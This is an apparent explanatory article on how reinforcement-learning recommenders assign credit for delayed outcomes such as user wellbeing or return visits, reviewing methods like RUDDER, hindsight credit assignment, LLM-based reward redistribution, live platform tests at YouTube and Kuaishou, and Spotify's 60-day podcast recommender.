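The network learns its forecasts from the same noisy outcomes. In the noisy version, even a perfect forecast moves only from 50.5% to 51% or 50% at the second item. With 5,000 users, chance alone typically produces gaps of about 1.4 percentage points between the running video and the clip at each irrelevant step, so the network can easily credit the wrong item. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards. The network can also miss the cause when a later state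 contains the same information. If the app's record at step ten shows that the user has watched a running video, the network can base its prediction on that record instead of on the second item. RUDDER counters this by feeding the network the changes between steps.

On three artificial tasks, RUDDER learned much faster than Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods, and its lead grew with the delay. One task resembles the ten recommendations. An agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. One opening loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while every other opening earns only 50. Results on 52 Atari video games were mixed. Compared with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly, RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and finished with higher scores on 29. It did better on games with long delays, such as Bowling. Each training run used 200 million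 frames. An emulator can generate that much experience, but a recommender can't collect it when each outcome takes 60 days. The network also handled only 500 frames at a time, and the paper reports problems with very long sequences, which would include a feed's 3,000 decisions.

Simpler versions omit the recurrent network. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that estimates a reward for each action in each situation so that the rewards add up to the observed total. Another gives each step an equal share, 0.1 in the example, and relies on averaging across users, much as Monte Carlo does. A third fits the total using random subsets of the steps, which simplifies the fitting but makes the estimates less accurate.

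### Working backwards from the outcome

Harutyunyan and colleagues turn the prediction around. Their method looks at what happened later and estimates which action probably came before it. They prove that

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + E[ Σ γᵏ × h(a | x, Xₖ) / π(a | x) × Rₖ ]

where r(x, a) is the immediate reward, π(a | x) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state x, and Xₖ and Rₖ are the state and reward k steps later. The term h(a | x, Xₖ) is the probability that a was the action, given that Xₖ followed. The sum runs over all later steps, and E is the average over sequences that the policy produces.

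In the example, suppose the final state shows only whether the user earned the reward. Every user who earned it saw a running video second, and the policy shows one there half the time, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. At the seventh step, half of the rewarded users saw a running video, so the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1. The advantage uses the ratio minus 1, so the seventh item gets exactly zero credit from every user, without relying on errors to cancel.

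That precision depends on knowing h. The learner estimates h with a classifier that predicts the action from the earlier state and the later outcome, but the classifier is also trained on noisy outcomes. In the noisy version, 50.5% of rewarded users saw a running video second, compared with 50% at the other steps. Distinguishing these percentages takes about 80,000 rewarded users, or 160,000 users in total. Predicting the action from the outcome adds no information over predicting the outcome from the action, because Bayes' rule converts one into the other. The classifier also becomes outdated whenever the policy changes, because h depends on how often the policy chooses each item.

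A final state that includes everything the user watched causes a different problem, because it shows which item came seventh. The ratio is then 2 for every item the user saw, so all ten get the same credit. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues prove in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that the method reduces to REINFORCE whenever each sequence of actions leads to a different state. Recommenders commonly use a user's history as the state, as X's newer ranking model does, so they come close to this worst case.

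Harutyunyan and colleagues also propose using the total return as the outcome, which removes the need for the detailed state but can introduce bias. In the example, this version correctly gives the running video in second place +0.5, but it gives the clip 0 instead of −0.5. This error arises because the formula assumes that any action could have come before any return, but a clip in second place never comes before a return of 1.

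Meulemans and colleagues instead use the reward itself, or features of whatever produced it, as the outcome u. Their contribution coefficient is

w(s, a, u) = p(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

where p(a | s, u) is the probability that a was the action in state s, given that u followed. For the second item in the example, w is +1 for the running video and −1 for the clip. For all other items it is 0, even if the state records everything the user watched.

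The researchers tested their method on a simple game. The agent can pick up a key at the start, then collects apples of varying value. 100 steps later, it can open a door to a treasure if it has the key. Given the true coefficients, their method solved the game almost immediately, while the state-based method barely improved on REINFORCE. With learned coefficients, their method also learned faster than the alternatives. As the distance between key and door increased, its performance stayed fairly stable while the other methods got worse. It worked by learning that the key has no effect on the apples. When the researchers gave one kind of apple the same value as the treasure, the version that identified outcomes by their value did noticeably worse, but the version that used learned features still worked.

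*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies and corrects a weakness in Meulemans and colleagues' method, which applies its coefficients only to later rewards and treats the immediate reward as REINFORCE does. Noisy immediate rewards can therefore swamp the signal even when the coefficients are perfect. The corrected method applies hindsight to both immediate and later rewards. If the only reward is a survey at the end, the two methods differ only in how they treat the last action, so the correction would do little for a wellbeing score.

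Their experiments are still informative because they varied delay and noise separately. In one game, a fruit falls for 39 steps, and the player can move a paddle only during the first few. Every step before the last gives a random, irrelevant reward. When only four moves had any effect and the noise was high, the corrected method did well, while an actor-critic method, which guides its policy with temporal-difference estimates, failed almost completely. With less noise, the actor-critic method was best at nearly every delay. It also did far better on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game with frequent and informative rewards. Hindsight is therefore most useful when the delay is long and the noise is high, as with wellbeing. However, the player in the fruit game needed up to a million training steps, or about 25,000 complete games, to learn to choose among three moves on a grid five columns wide.

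That success was partly due to the meaningful reward being recognisable. The final reward differed in size from the random ones, just as the treasure usually differed from the apples. A wellbeing score on day 60 is a single number that combines the effects of the running course with those of sleep, work and family. Because it contains no separate rewards to distinguish, the coefficients would be close to zero for every recommendation.

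Some methods try to remove the influence of outside events. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses the question of what would have happened if only the action had been different. It uses information from later in the sequence to subtract the effects of luck. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides the reward using a causal model of the task and a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. If a friend invited Nadia to a running club in week five, either approach would ideally separate the invitation's effect from the video's, but this would be difficult if the app had no data about the invitation.

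### Prior knowledge from a language model

Because all of these methods have to learn what matters from the outcomes themselves, researchers have turned to language models, which already contain a great deal of knowledge about causes. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Reward*, use one to decide which features of a step are worth considering. Their method, LaRe, gives GPT-4o a description of the task and of the data recorded at each step. GPT-4o drafts several programs that convert a step into a few scores, and then combines them into a better one. LaRe runs this program on sample data and returns any error messages until the program works. A small neural network f then converts the scores φ into a reward for each step, and training minimises

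[ R − Σ f(φ(sₜ, aₜ)) ]²

where R is the total reward, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. For the ten recommendations, the program might score whether an item teaches a skill, suggests exercise or repeats an earlier item. The network f would still learn from noisy outcomes, but it would have only a few scores to weigh. It could not recover a cause that the scores omit, such as an item's position in the sequence.

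In a task where a simulated humanoid robot learns to stand up, the program reduced 376 measurements to between five and six scores on average. The scores' correlation with the true reward for each step averaged 0.49, compared with 0.20 for the raw measurements. LaRe outperformed earlier decomposition methods on simulated robots and on games with up to 30 agents, and agents trained with it sometimes did better than agents trained on the true rewards. Qu and colleagues suggest this happened because the program also scored qualities the official reward left out, such as stability.

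The robot tasks suit this approach because the total reward is exactly the sum of the step rewards, and a language model can easily list what standing up requires. Nobody has a comparable list for how a video affects a person's mood two months later, and most of a wellbeing score depends on things outside the app.

In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), two of whom work at Spotify, have a language model assign the credit itself. In their method, Explanatory World Models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a completed sequence and its outcome, then lists the earlier events that explain the outcome and gives each a weight from 0 to 1. It can also explain those events by still earlier ones.

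A fixed procedure then moves the reward from the event where it arrived to that event's causes, without changing the total. It drops any cause whose weight is below a threshold, rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, and gives each remaining cause its share. If a cause has an explanation of its own, the procedure divides that cause's share in the same way. It stops at a chosen depth, when no earlier cause remains, or when the share becomes too small.

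Suppose the user in the example searches for a training plan after the sixth item. The language model attributes the final reward to the search, with a weight of 0.6, and to the second item, with a weight of 0.3. After rescaling, the search gets two-thirds of the reward and the second item gets one-third. The model attributes the search to the second item alone, so at a depth of two, the search's share also moves back to the second item, which then gets the whole reward. At a depth of one, the search would keep its two-thirds.

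Because none of this attribution is learned from the app's own outcomes, it doesn't require tens of thousands of users. But it can be wrong in ways that more users won't fix. In the noisy version, 51% of users who see the running video second earn the reward, and 50% would have earned it anyway. If the video never prevents a reward, it made the difference for only one in 51 of these successful users. A language model given their histories would probably attribute all of their rewards to the video.

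Rescaling makes this worse. If only one earlier event has a weight above the threshold, it receives the entire reward, even if that weight is 0.2. The procedure assigns none of the reward to events outside the app, and it leaves the reward where it arrived only if no earlier event passes the threshold.

Keeping the total reward constant doesn't prevent every mistake, because many algorithms evaluate an action only by the rewards that come after it. If the language model moves the reward to the first item when the second was the true cause, no reward remains for the second item and it looks useless. Any discounting would also make the first item look better than it is. RUDDER's preferred version avoids this problem because its forecast at each step uses only what has happened so far.

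### Tests in games

Corcoll and colleagues first tested the method on Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. They added up the rewards for tool-making and related achievements and gave the total only at the end of each episode, which was limited to 150, 300, 500 or 1,000 steps. PPO scored close to random play. Explanatory World Models beat LaRe at every length, narrowly at 150 steps and with about twice the return at 1,000.

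In one Crafter episode, the agent earned 4.0 points for collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. At a depth of one, the procedure divided the points among these three achievements. Credit reached the table and the wooden pickaxe, which had made the later achievements possible, only at a depth of two. The comparisons with PPO and LaRe used a depth of one, so the procedure helped even when it traced only part of the chain of causes.

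In WordCraft, the agent combines pairs of items to create a target item. It gets up to 50 attempts and a reward only if it succeeds. All methods solved the version that needed two combinations. When the target needed three, PPO did little better than chance and LaRe barely learned, but Explanatory World Models came close to an oracle that knew the true recipes.

These gains on long delays are real, but they come from worlds with fixed rules. Making a wooden sword always requires wood, and a language model has probably learned this before it processes any episodes. A correct explanation of one success is therefore useful in all the others. By contrast, a video about running affects different people's lives in different ways, and there is no fixed rule to check an explanation against.

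### Tests on recommendation

The first recommendation test used KuaiRand, a public dataset of video-feed logs that includes some randomly shown videos. Corcoll and colleagues took 1,000 user sessions, 700 for training and 300 for testing. Claude read each training history together with a record of how much the user returned afterwards, and chose up to five videos that might explain it. The researchers used this credit to weight the examples when training a small language model to predict whether a user would engage with a video or skip it.

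The study compared six prompts based on different theories of explanation. One had the model check whether the outcome would be less expected without a given event, but this check relied on the model's judgement, not an experiment. The prompt with the best AUC called for explanations that covered a broad range of the user's behaviour, and it raised AUC by 1.99 percentage points over equal weighting. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. On four measures of how well the model ranked the right video among 100 candidates, LaRe improved most. The prompt with the best AUC hardly changed one measure and slightly worsened another.

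The AUC gain is small for a test of this size. With 213 positive and 87 negative examples, a single AUC has a sampling error of around 3 points, although comparing two models on the same users cancels some of it. The researchers trained each model three times but tested every run on the same 300 examples, so their error bars don't show how much the result would vary with other users. Although the credit came from whether people returned, the test measured a short-term outcome, whether they engaged with one video, so it doesn't show that the new model would bring more people back.

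The second test used a simulator based on KuaiRand. A simulated session ends when a video's tags overlap too much with those of recent videos, as if the user were bored. Explanatory World Models inferred a rule against showing any video that shares a tag with the last five. The researchers added this rule to the recommender as a filter and also tried a stricter version that covered the whole session. An oracle used the simulator's actual rule.

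| Recommender | Return per session | Videos per session | Reward per video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline without a filter | 3.8 | 8.1 | 0.467 |
| Five-video rule | 6.7 | 12.3 | 0.546 |
| Whole-session rule | 13.2 | 30 | 0.442 |
| Oracle | 15.7 | 30 | 0.522 |

The five-video rule increased both session length and reward per video. The whole-session rule increased total reward much more, but entirely by extending sessions to the simulator's limit of 30 videos. Sessions became 3.7 times as long, while reward per video fell by about 5%. Longer sessions, like more minutes watched, aren't evidence of wellbeing.

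The experiment also didn't test credit assignment in the usual sense. The filters blocked certain choices without redistributing rewards, and Corcoll and colleagues caution against treating the gains as evidence for reward redistribution. When they did redistribute rewards in this environment, their method did worse than training on the reward for each video. The videos were identified mainly by anonymous numbers rather than descriptions, which gave the language model little to reason about.

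Redistribution did better in a film simulator based on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. It beat splitting the reward equally, giving it all at the end, and even using the true reward for each film. Hiding the film titles removed some of the benefit. This setup offers little evidence about delayed effects. Each film's reward depended only on the user and the film, so an early recommendation couldn't change how much the user would like a later one. The prompt also included each film's average rating. The language model could therefore do well by recognising good films, without tracing the consequences of any recommendation.

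The last test used logs from a global streaming service. A language model linked each past recommendation to later events in the user's history, and the number of events linked with high confidence became the reward. The researchers trained a recommender on this reward and tested it by replaying held-out logs. The item that the service had actually shown appeared in the new recommender's list 3.75 times as often as in the baseline's (95% confidence interval 2.62 to 5.79). The ratio was 3.86 for items that the user went on to stream again and 4.00 for items followed by at least two streams.

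The second and third figures mostly follow from the first, because a recommendation counted toward them only if the new system had reproduced it. Among the reproduced recommendations, the share that led to another stream was only about 3% higher than the baseline's (3.86 / 3.75 ≈ 1.03), which is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The replay mainly shows that the new recommender agreed more often with the old one's choices. No user saw its lists, so the researchers couldn't observe how people would have responded to anything the service hadn't shown. The researchers compared it only with a model trained to imitate the logs, so a simpler reward, such as a count of later streams, might have done as well.

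Corcoll and colleagues point out that a service can reuse its explanations when it changes the reward, because the explanations describe how events are connected, not how much those events are worth. This would help a service that decided to value the same outcome differently, but switching from retention to wellbeing changes the outcome itself and would require new explanations.

Explanations may be more useful for choosing what to test. A good shortlist from a language model could save much of the work of searching thousands of decisions for the few that matter, although testing even one could still take millions of people. In principle, researchers could do a small check of this kind with KuaiRand's randomly shown videos by comparing the credit given to a type of video with its measured effect on whether people return. Corcoll and colleagues used those videos only to test predictions of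 engagement.

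## Live platform tests of reinforcement learning: from one session to user return

Corcoll and colleagues replayed streaming logs, so no user saw the new recommendations. Large platforms can show new recommendations to users in an A/B test, and several have published such tests of reinforcement learning since 2018. Most of the systems learned from rewards that arrived within minutes or hours, though a few also included how soon users returned in the reward.

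### Several hours of viewing on YouTube

YouTube uses several models, called candidate generators, to narrow millions of videos to a few hundred, which another model then ranks. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained one of these generators with REINFORCE. A video that the user doesn't click gets zero reward. For a clicked video, the return is the sum of the rewards from the next 4 to 10 hours.

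The logs came from a mixture of earlier policies, so plain REINFORCE would favour the items those policies had shown most. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old policy that shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. By their formula, plain REINFORCE learns to choose the best item 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst.

Their correction multiplies each logged example by π/β, the new policy's probability of choosing the item divided by the old policies' probability. With this correction, the learner in the simulation settles on the best item. A complete correction would also include a ratio for every later recommendation, but the product of those ratios would be extremely noisy, so the researchers kept only the first ratio and capped it at e³, or about 20. The later rewards credited to a recommendation therefore reflect what the old policies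 recommended afterwards. If those policies rarely offered part two of a running course, part one gets little credit, even if the new policy would offer part two every time.

A second correction accounts for the generator supplying several videos at once. If the generator draws K times, a video with probability π on each draw appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ, and the correction multiplies the update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. With K = 16, this factor is nearly 16 for a very unlikely video, 0.56 at π = 0.2 and almost zero at π = 0.5. The learner therefore stops promoting a video once it is almost sure to appear, which lets the probabilities of other good videos rise.

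Chen and colleagues tested these changes one after another, for several days each. Training on data from a policy that sometimes explored raised viewing time by 0.07% in a test on 5% of users. The first correction produced no significant change in viewing time but raised the number of videos watched by 0.53%. The second raised viewing time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos watched by 0.16%. The researchers interpreted the extra videos in the earlier test as a sign of greater enjoyment. By that interpretation, the second correction made people enjoy YouTube slightly less, even though it raised viewing time.

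In every test, both groups' models used the same reward, so the results show the value of the corrections but not whether looking 4 to 10 hours ahead worked better than optimising for the next click.

### Dividing a list's value among its items

A home page shows a whole list at once, and a learner can't try every list. Ordered lists of ten from 300 candidates number about 5 × 10²⁴. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, avoid the problem with a method called SlateQ, which rests on two assumptions. The user picks at most one item from the list, and only that item affects the reward and the user's next state. The value of a list A is then

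Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) × Q̄(s, i)

where P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks item i, and Q̄(s, i) is the expected return once the user has picked it. The sum includes the option of picking nothing.

Suppose Nadia's list holds a running video and a music clip. She has a 10% chance of picking the running video, which leads to 30 minutes of viewing on average, and a 30% chance of picking the clip, which leads to 12. If she picks neither, she watches 5 minutes of something else. Her expected viewing time is 3 + 3.6 + 3 = 9.6 minutes. Suppose the platform then replaces the clip with a cookery video that is a third as tempting but leads to 20 minutes. In the choice model that Ie and colleagues use, the chances become 12.5% for each video and 75% for neither, and her expected viewing time rises to 10 minutes. That makes the new list better, although she is less likely to pick anything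 from it.

The learner estimates Q̄ by temporal-difference learning and uses the same formula to value the next list. In a simulation with 20 items and lists of three, this method's average return was 6.3% higher than that of random choice. A learner that treated each of the 1,140 possible lists as a separate action achieved a 2.2% improvement over random choice.

The second assumption leaves out anything the user scrolls past. Ie and colleagues acknowledge that unclicked items might affect a user's later curiosity, but consider the assumption a reasonable simplification for engagement. It would be less reasonable for wellbeing, since an upsetting headline can affect someone who never opens the story.

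SlateQ ran on YouTube's home page for three weeks, for a small fraction of users. It ranked videos by their appeal multiplied by Q̄, a shortcut that ignores competition between items. In Nadia's case, this shortcut would have kept the clip. The new model had the same network structure and inputs as the existing one but predicted long-term instead of immediate engagement, which makes this a much better test of the horizon's effect than the REINFORCE experiments. Sessions in the test group had significantly more engagement time, but the paper plots the gain over the three weeks without giving an overall figure.

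The system's time horizon is also unclear. It discounted rewards by elapsed time and followed each user for up to "N days", but the paper gives neither N nor the discount. Maystre and colleagues interpret the system as optimising a single viewing session.

### A bonus for coming back

Two other early systems gave some weight to return visits. *DRN* (2018), by Zheng and colleagues, describes a news recommender whose reward was 1 for a click plus 0.05 times an activeness score. The score fell while the user was away and rose with each return. In a month-long test, the researchers divided 64,610 users of a commercial news app among ten algorithms, about 6,500 to each.

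A version that ignored future rewards had a click-through rate of 1.00%, and including them with a discount factor of 0.4 raised it to 1.11%. Adding the activeness score lowered it to 0.89%, and a better exploration method then raised it to 1.13%. The paper says the score made users more active, but the live results cover only recommendation accuracy and the variety of articles clicked. The discount factor came from a search for the settings with the best click-through rate, so the short horizon resulted partly from tuning for clicks.

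Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, designed FeedRec for an online shopping feed. Its reward weighted clicks at 1, and browsing depth and quick returns at 0.005 each. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward at the end of an average 13-item visit counts for about 28% of its full value when credited to the first item.

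FeedRec had no live test because its designers considered one too expensive and potentially harmful to users' experience. They instead reweighted old logs and estimated an average of 3.9 days between visits, compared with 5.7 for the best alternative. The logs covered 17 days, with the first 15 used for training and the last two for testing. Two days of test data can't show whether someone came back four days after a recommendation made in that period.

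### Time until return as a reward

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns directly from return times, which the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou put into production. Like X's ranking code, Kuaishou's multiplies predicted reactions by weights and adds up the results. At each request, the policy chooses eight weights between 0 and 4, for predictions such as watch time, likes and follows, and the app shows the six videos with the highest scores. This makes the problem much smaller, because the learner judges combinations of weights instead of millions of videos. It also means that the learner assigns credit to the weights, not to particular videos.

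The return-time reward is zero until the last request of a session, when it becomes the time until the user next opens the app. The learner tries to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the gap after the current session, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on. Cai and colleagues set γ to 0.95 between sessions and apply no discount within a session, so a long session doesn't weaken the signal. The effective horizon is 20 sessions. That is nearly three weeks for someone who opens the app once a day, but only four days for someone who opens it five times a day.

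Return times are noisy and vary greatly between users, so the system divides each one by the user's expected return time to get a score, where lower is better. Suppose 60% of returns happen within 10 hours. A separate model estimates each user's chance of returning within those 10 hours. For a heavy user with a 90% chance, the system sets the expected return time at (1 − 0.9) × 10 = 1 hour. For a light user with a 20% chance, it sets 8 hours. If both return after 2 hours, the heavy user's score is 2 and the light user's is 0.25.

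This removes differences that the model can predict, such as how active someone usually is, but not the effect of a busy week at work. The system also caps the score at 3, so for the light user, a gap of 24 hours counts the same as a gap of a month. The cap stops rare long absences from dominating the training, but it also means the score can't distinguish someone who left for a day from someone who left for good.

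The system has separate policies for heavy and light users, because heavy users would otherwise dominate the learning. It also estimates a second return from watch time, likes and other immediate reactions, plus a bonus for unfamiliar situations. The policies' training objective weights the two returns equally, so engagement remains part of the target.

In a simulator built from KuaiRand, a basic version that counted only the next gap between visits reached an average gap of 2.00 days. Counting later gaps as well, with γ = 0.9, reduced the average to 1.96 days, and adding the full system's other techniques produced a larger reduction, to 1.89 days.

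In the live test, Cai and colleagues split users at random between the new system and a standard method that searches for good ranking weights by trial and error. The test ran for more than 100 days. The paper doesn't give group sizes. After day 100, users of the new system opened the app 0.45% more often. Daily active users were up by 0.2%, next-day retention by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. If these are relative gains, about 53 more people came back the next day for every 100,000 who would have come back anyway.

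The gains grew slowly until day 80 and then rose sharply until day 100, so a two-week test would have missed most of them. Cai and colleagues attribute the growth to continued training but don't explain the sharp rise. Because the control group used an entirely different method, the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the return-time reward.

### Relationships between users and authors

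The reward horizon in a later Kuaishou system sounds much longer. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats each user and author as a pair, and one step lasts from one interaction between them to the next. The system earns a reward when the user clicks, watches for long enough, follows the author or sends a paid virtual gift. With a discount factor of 0.9, the effective horizon is about ten interactions, which could be spread over months for a viewer who rarely sees the author.

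However, the system learns without waiting months. The company's shortened logs contained the pair's previous interaction only 47% of the time. The researchers trained a network to predict the pair's next state, and the temporal-difference update uses this prediction in place of the real state. They prove that the resulting error in the Q-value is at most Lε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest prediction error and L is how sharply the reward can change with the state. The multiplier 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Raising γ to lengthen the horizon therefore makes the learner depend much more on predictions that it may never compare with the real next state.

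Their first live test ran from July to October 2024 on the live-streaming feed of Kwai, Kuaishou's overseas app, and gave the new system to 20% of users, or more than 20 million people. Revenue rose by 38.6% (95% confidence interval 13.4% to 60.3%), and the number of people sending gifts each week rose by 5.4%. The paper describes the intervals as based on the central limit theorem. Such intervals should be centred on the estimate, but these aren't, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

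If gifts supplied all the revenue, the average giver spent about 32% more. Some may have been glad to support a favourite streamer and others may have regretted it, but the reward was the same in both cases. A second test, on 20% of users of Kuaishou's short-video feed in November and December 2024, had much smaller effects. Watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

### Generative recommenders

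Generative recommenders often represent each item as a short sequence of codes and generate those codes one at a time, much as a chatbot generates words. Kuaishou's OneRec uses one such model to both find and rank videos. The first version, described in *OneRec* (2025), was tested on 1% of the main feed's traffic and raised watch time by 1.21%, or by 1.68% with further training on preferences. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) covers tests on two feeds with 400 million daily users. With a reward model choosing among the generated videos, time in the app rose by 0.54% on one feed and 1.24% on the other. LT7, a measure of continued use over seven days, rose by 0.05% and 0.08%, respectively.

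Reinforcement learning plays a different role here than in the return-time system. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) reports that OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC, learn to agree with a reward model, in effect the platform's ranker, and do not optimise long-term reward. Their training therefore accounts for outcomes only as far ahead as the ranker predicts them.

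Other recent systems also favour quick signals. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a two-week test on Kuaishou's live-streaming service. The system's designers chose to optimise for clicks because they are more frequent and stable than follows or gifts. The click-through rate rose by 0.39% and watch time by 0.69%. *GenRec* (2026) describes a month-long test on the shopping site JD, in which each version received 10% of traffic. A model trained only to imitate past behaviour raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3%. Adding reinforcement learning increased these gains to 9.5% and 8.7%, so most of the improvement came from the generative model itself.

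A higher reward in training doesn't guarantee more engagement, even in the short term. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a two-week test in which a model produced no significant change in users' behaviour, although some of its offline scores from the reward model had improved. A revised method, which trains only on examples where the reward model seems reliable, raised three engagement measures by 0.27% to 0.43% in a later test of about a week.

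Retention can also rise when it isn't the reward. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a seven-day test on Kwai in Brazil, with 7.32% of devices in the test group. The new version added separate components for watch time, sharing and new content, and the number of users retained after seven days rose by 0.19%. A gain in retention is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned which decisions bring people back.

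### How far ahead the rewards reach

Matveev and colleagues' system recommends music and plans over an unbroken run of recommended tracks. It keeps several of the later probability ratios that YouTube's version dropped, but they tested it only on logs and with a model of user responses. The table compares its horizon with the others, using the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) wherever a paper gives a discount factor.

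| System | What earns the reward | Discount or time limit | Approximate horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *DRN* | Clicks, with a small bonus for activeness | 0.4 per recommendation | 2 recommendations |
| OneRec, as Matveev and colleagues describe it | Agreement with the ranker | None | No long-term reward |
| FeedRec, by Zou and colleagues | Clicks, browsing depth, quick returns | 0.9 per item | 10 items |
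| Session-level music system, by Matveev and colleagues | Likes and share of track played | 0.9 per track | 10 tracks |
| YouTube's REINFORCE, by Chen and colleagues | Clicks and other activity | 4–10 hours | 4–10 hours |
| SlateQ, by Ie and colleagues | Engagement | Undisclosed | At most an undisclosed number of days |
| User-author value, by Li and colleagues | Clicks, views, follows, gifts | 0.9 per interaction | 10 interactions with one author |
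| Kuaishou's retention system, by Cai and colleagues | Short gaps between visits, plus engagement | 0.95 per session | 20 sessions |

The newest systems don't have the longest horizons. Spotify's podcast recommender reaches 60 days, but only by predicting a much narrower outcome.

### From a better metric to a better decision

Where a platform assigned users at random, the new policy almost certainly caused the significant gains. Attributing those gains to one feature of the policy requires a control group whose policy differs only in that feature, as in the SlateQ test and the news app's comparison with and without future rewards.

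Even those comparisons don't test whether individual decisions got the right credit. SlateQ assigns a value to every video it ranks, but the live test measured only the total effect of using those values. The values could be wrong for most videos and still raise average viewing time, as long as the gains from good choices exceeded the losses from bad ones.

Gains in viewing, spending or return visits also do not show that people were better off. Platforms can detect tiny changes in these measures because they log every user. If 80% of Kuaishou's users normally come back the next day, the 0.053% gain in next-day retention is about 0.001 SD, and detecting it from a single day's data would take about 28 million people. Detecting a wellbeing gain of the same size would take about 28 million completed questionnaires. However, during an ordinary live test, a platform of this size could collect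 the 8,700 questionnaires needed to detect a wellbeing effect of 0.06 SD.

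## Spotify's podcast recommender: long-term optimisation by narrowing the outcome

Maystre and colleagues built the best-documented recommender that learns from outcomes 60 days away, for podcasts at Spotify, the audio streaming service. It predicts only whether a person will keep coming back to the recommended show, not how the recommendation will change everything they listen to over those two months.

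### Habits with single shows

The method is based on the hypothesis that recommendations matter in the long run because they help people form habits with particular shows, such as a short news programme every morning. Maystre and colleagues thought it plausible, though, that the show a person is most likely to try today is also close to the best one to recommend in the long run, in which case the usual short-term approach would already be nearly optimal.

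To follow a habit, the system keeps a record of each user's history with each show. The record is a set of running averages, which the system updates once a day:

z ← αz + (1 − α) × (1 if the user listened to the show that day, 0 if not)

Each average has its own α between 0 and 1, so some reflect the last few days and others the last few months. With α = 0.9, a first day of listening moves z from 0 to 0.1, and a week without listening brings it back down to about 0.05. One play would hardly change a general profile of someone's tastes, but it changes this record immediately, so a single recommendation can have a measurable effect through it.

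The reward is 1 for each show the user listens to on a given day, so three hours with one show count the same as five minutes.

### Reducing the Q-function to two predictions

The Q-value of recommending a show is the expected sum of these rewards over the following weeks. Because the reward is a sum over every show in the catalogue, the Q-value is too. Maystre and colleagues use two assumptions to remove almost all of its terms.

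The first assumption is that recommendations have no indirect effects. If the app doesn't recommend a particular show today, later listening to that show doesn't depend on which other show the app recommended instead. Suppose Nadia also listens to podcasts, and the app is choosing between a running podcast and a comedy podcast. Under this assumption, she will listen to her favourite history podcast equally often either way, so the system can ignore it and compare only how much each recommendation increases her listening to the show it promotes.

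They also assume that a recommendation affects later listening to a show only through the user's next state with that show. Under this assumption, once Nadia has played the running podcast for the first time, whether she found it on the home page or by searching doesn't affect her later listening to it. This is a surrogacy assumption, with the updated listening record as the surrogate.

Together, these assumptions give

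Q = constant + [P(listen if recommended) − P(listen if not)] × [1 + V(after listening) − V(after not listening)]

The constant is the same for every show the app could recommend. V is the number of later days on which the user will probably return to the show, and the 1 stands for today's listening. In practice the researchers counted returns over a fixed 60-day window without discounting, although a discount factor of 59/60 gives the same effective horizon.

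The formula becomes simpler for shows that the user has never tried. Spotify's catalogue is so large that a user is unlikely to come across any particular new show today without help. The researchers checked this with a group of users for whom the system selected promotions but didn't display them. These users were about a tenth as likely to discover the selected show as users who saw the promotion. Both "not" terms are therefore close to zero, and dropping them leaves

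Score = P(listen) × (1 + predicted return days)

If Nadia has a 10% chance of trying the comedy podcast and would return to it on 2 later days, its score is 0.10 × (1 + 2) = 0.30. If she has a 6% chance of trying the running podcast and would return to it on 9 later days, its score is 0.06 × (1 + 9) = 0.60. Spotify's recommender would choose the running podcast because it produces twice as many expected days of listening, while a recommender that maximises immediate plays would choose the comedy.

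Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that indirect effects probably exist. A new show may replace other listening or encourage more of it, and a bad recommendation may annoy someone into closing the app. An effect of the same size for every recommended show would cancel out of the comparison. If half of the expected days with either podcast came at the expense of other shows, both scores would halve and the running podcast would still win. But if the running podcast displaced other shows on 80% of its days and the comedy on only 20%, the net gains would be 0.12 for the running podcast and 0.24 for the comedy, and the system would have made the wrong choice. This is plausible because a show that fills someone's daily commute may well displace more listening than one they play now and then.

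### Predicting who will return

Spotify already had a neural network that predicted whether someone would play a recommended show, so the researchers only needed a new model to predict how many days the person would return. For each show, they collected users who had discovered it more than 60 days earlier and counted on how many of the next 59 days each user came back. They fitted a linear regression to predict this count from a list of numbers summarising the user's tastes at the time of discovery. For shows with few listeners, they pulled the estimates towards an informed initial guess.

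The surrogacy assumption let the researchers pool discoveries from every part of the app over a long period, instead of using only those that followed a home-page recommendation. In their first live test, the median show had 7,000 past discoveries to learn from.

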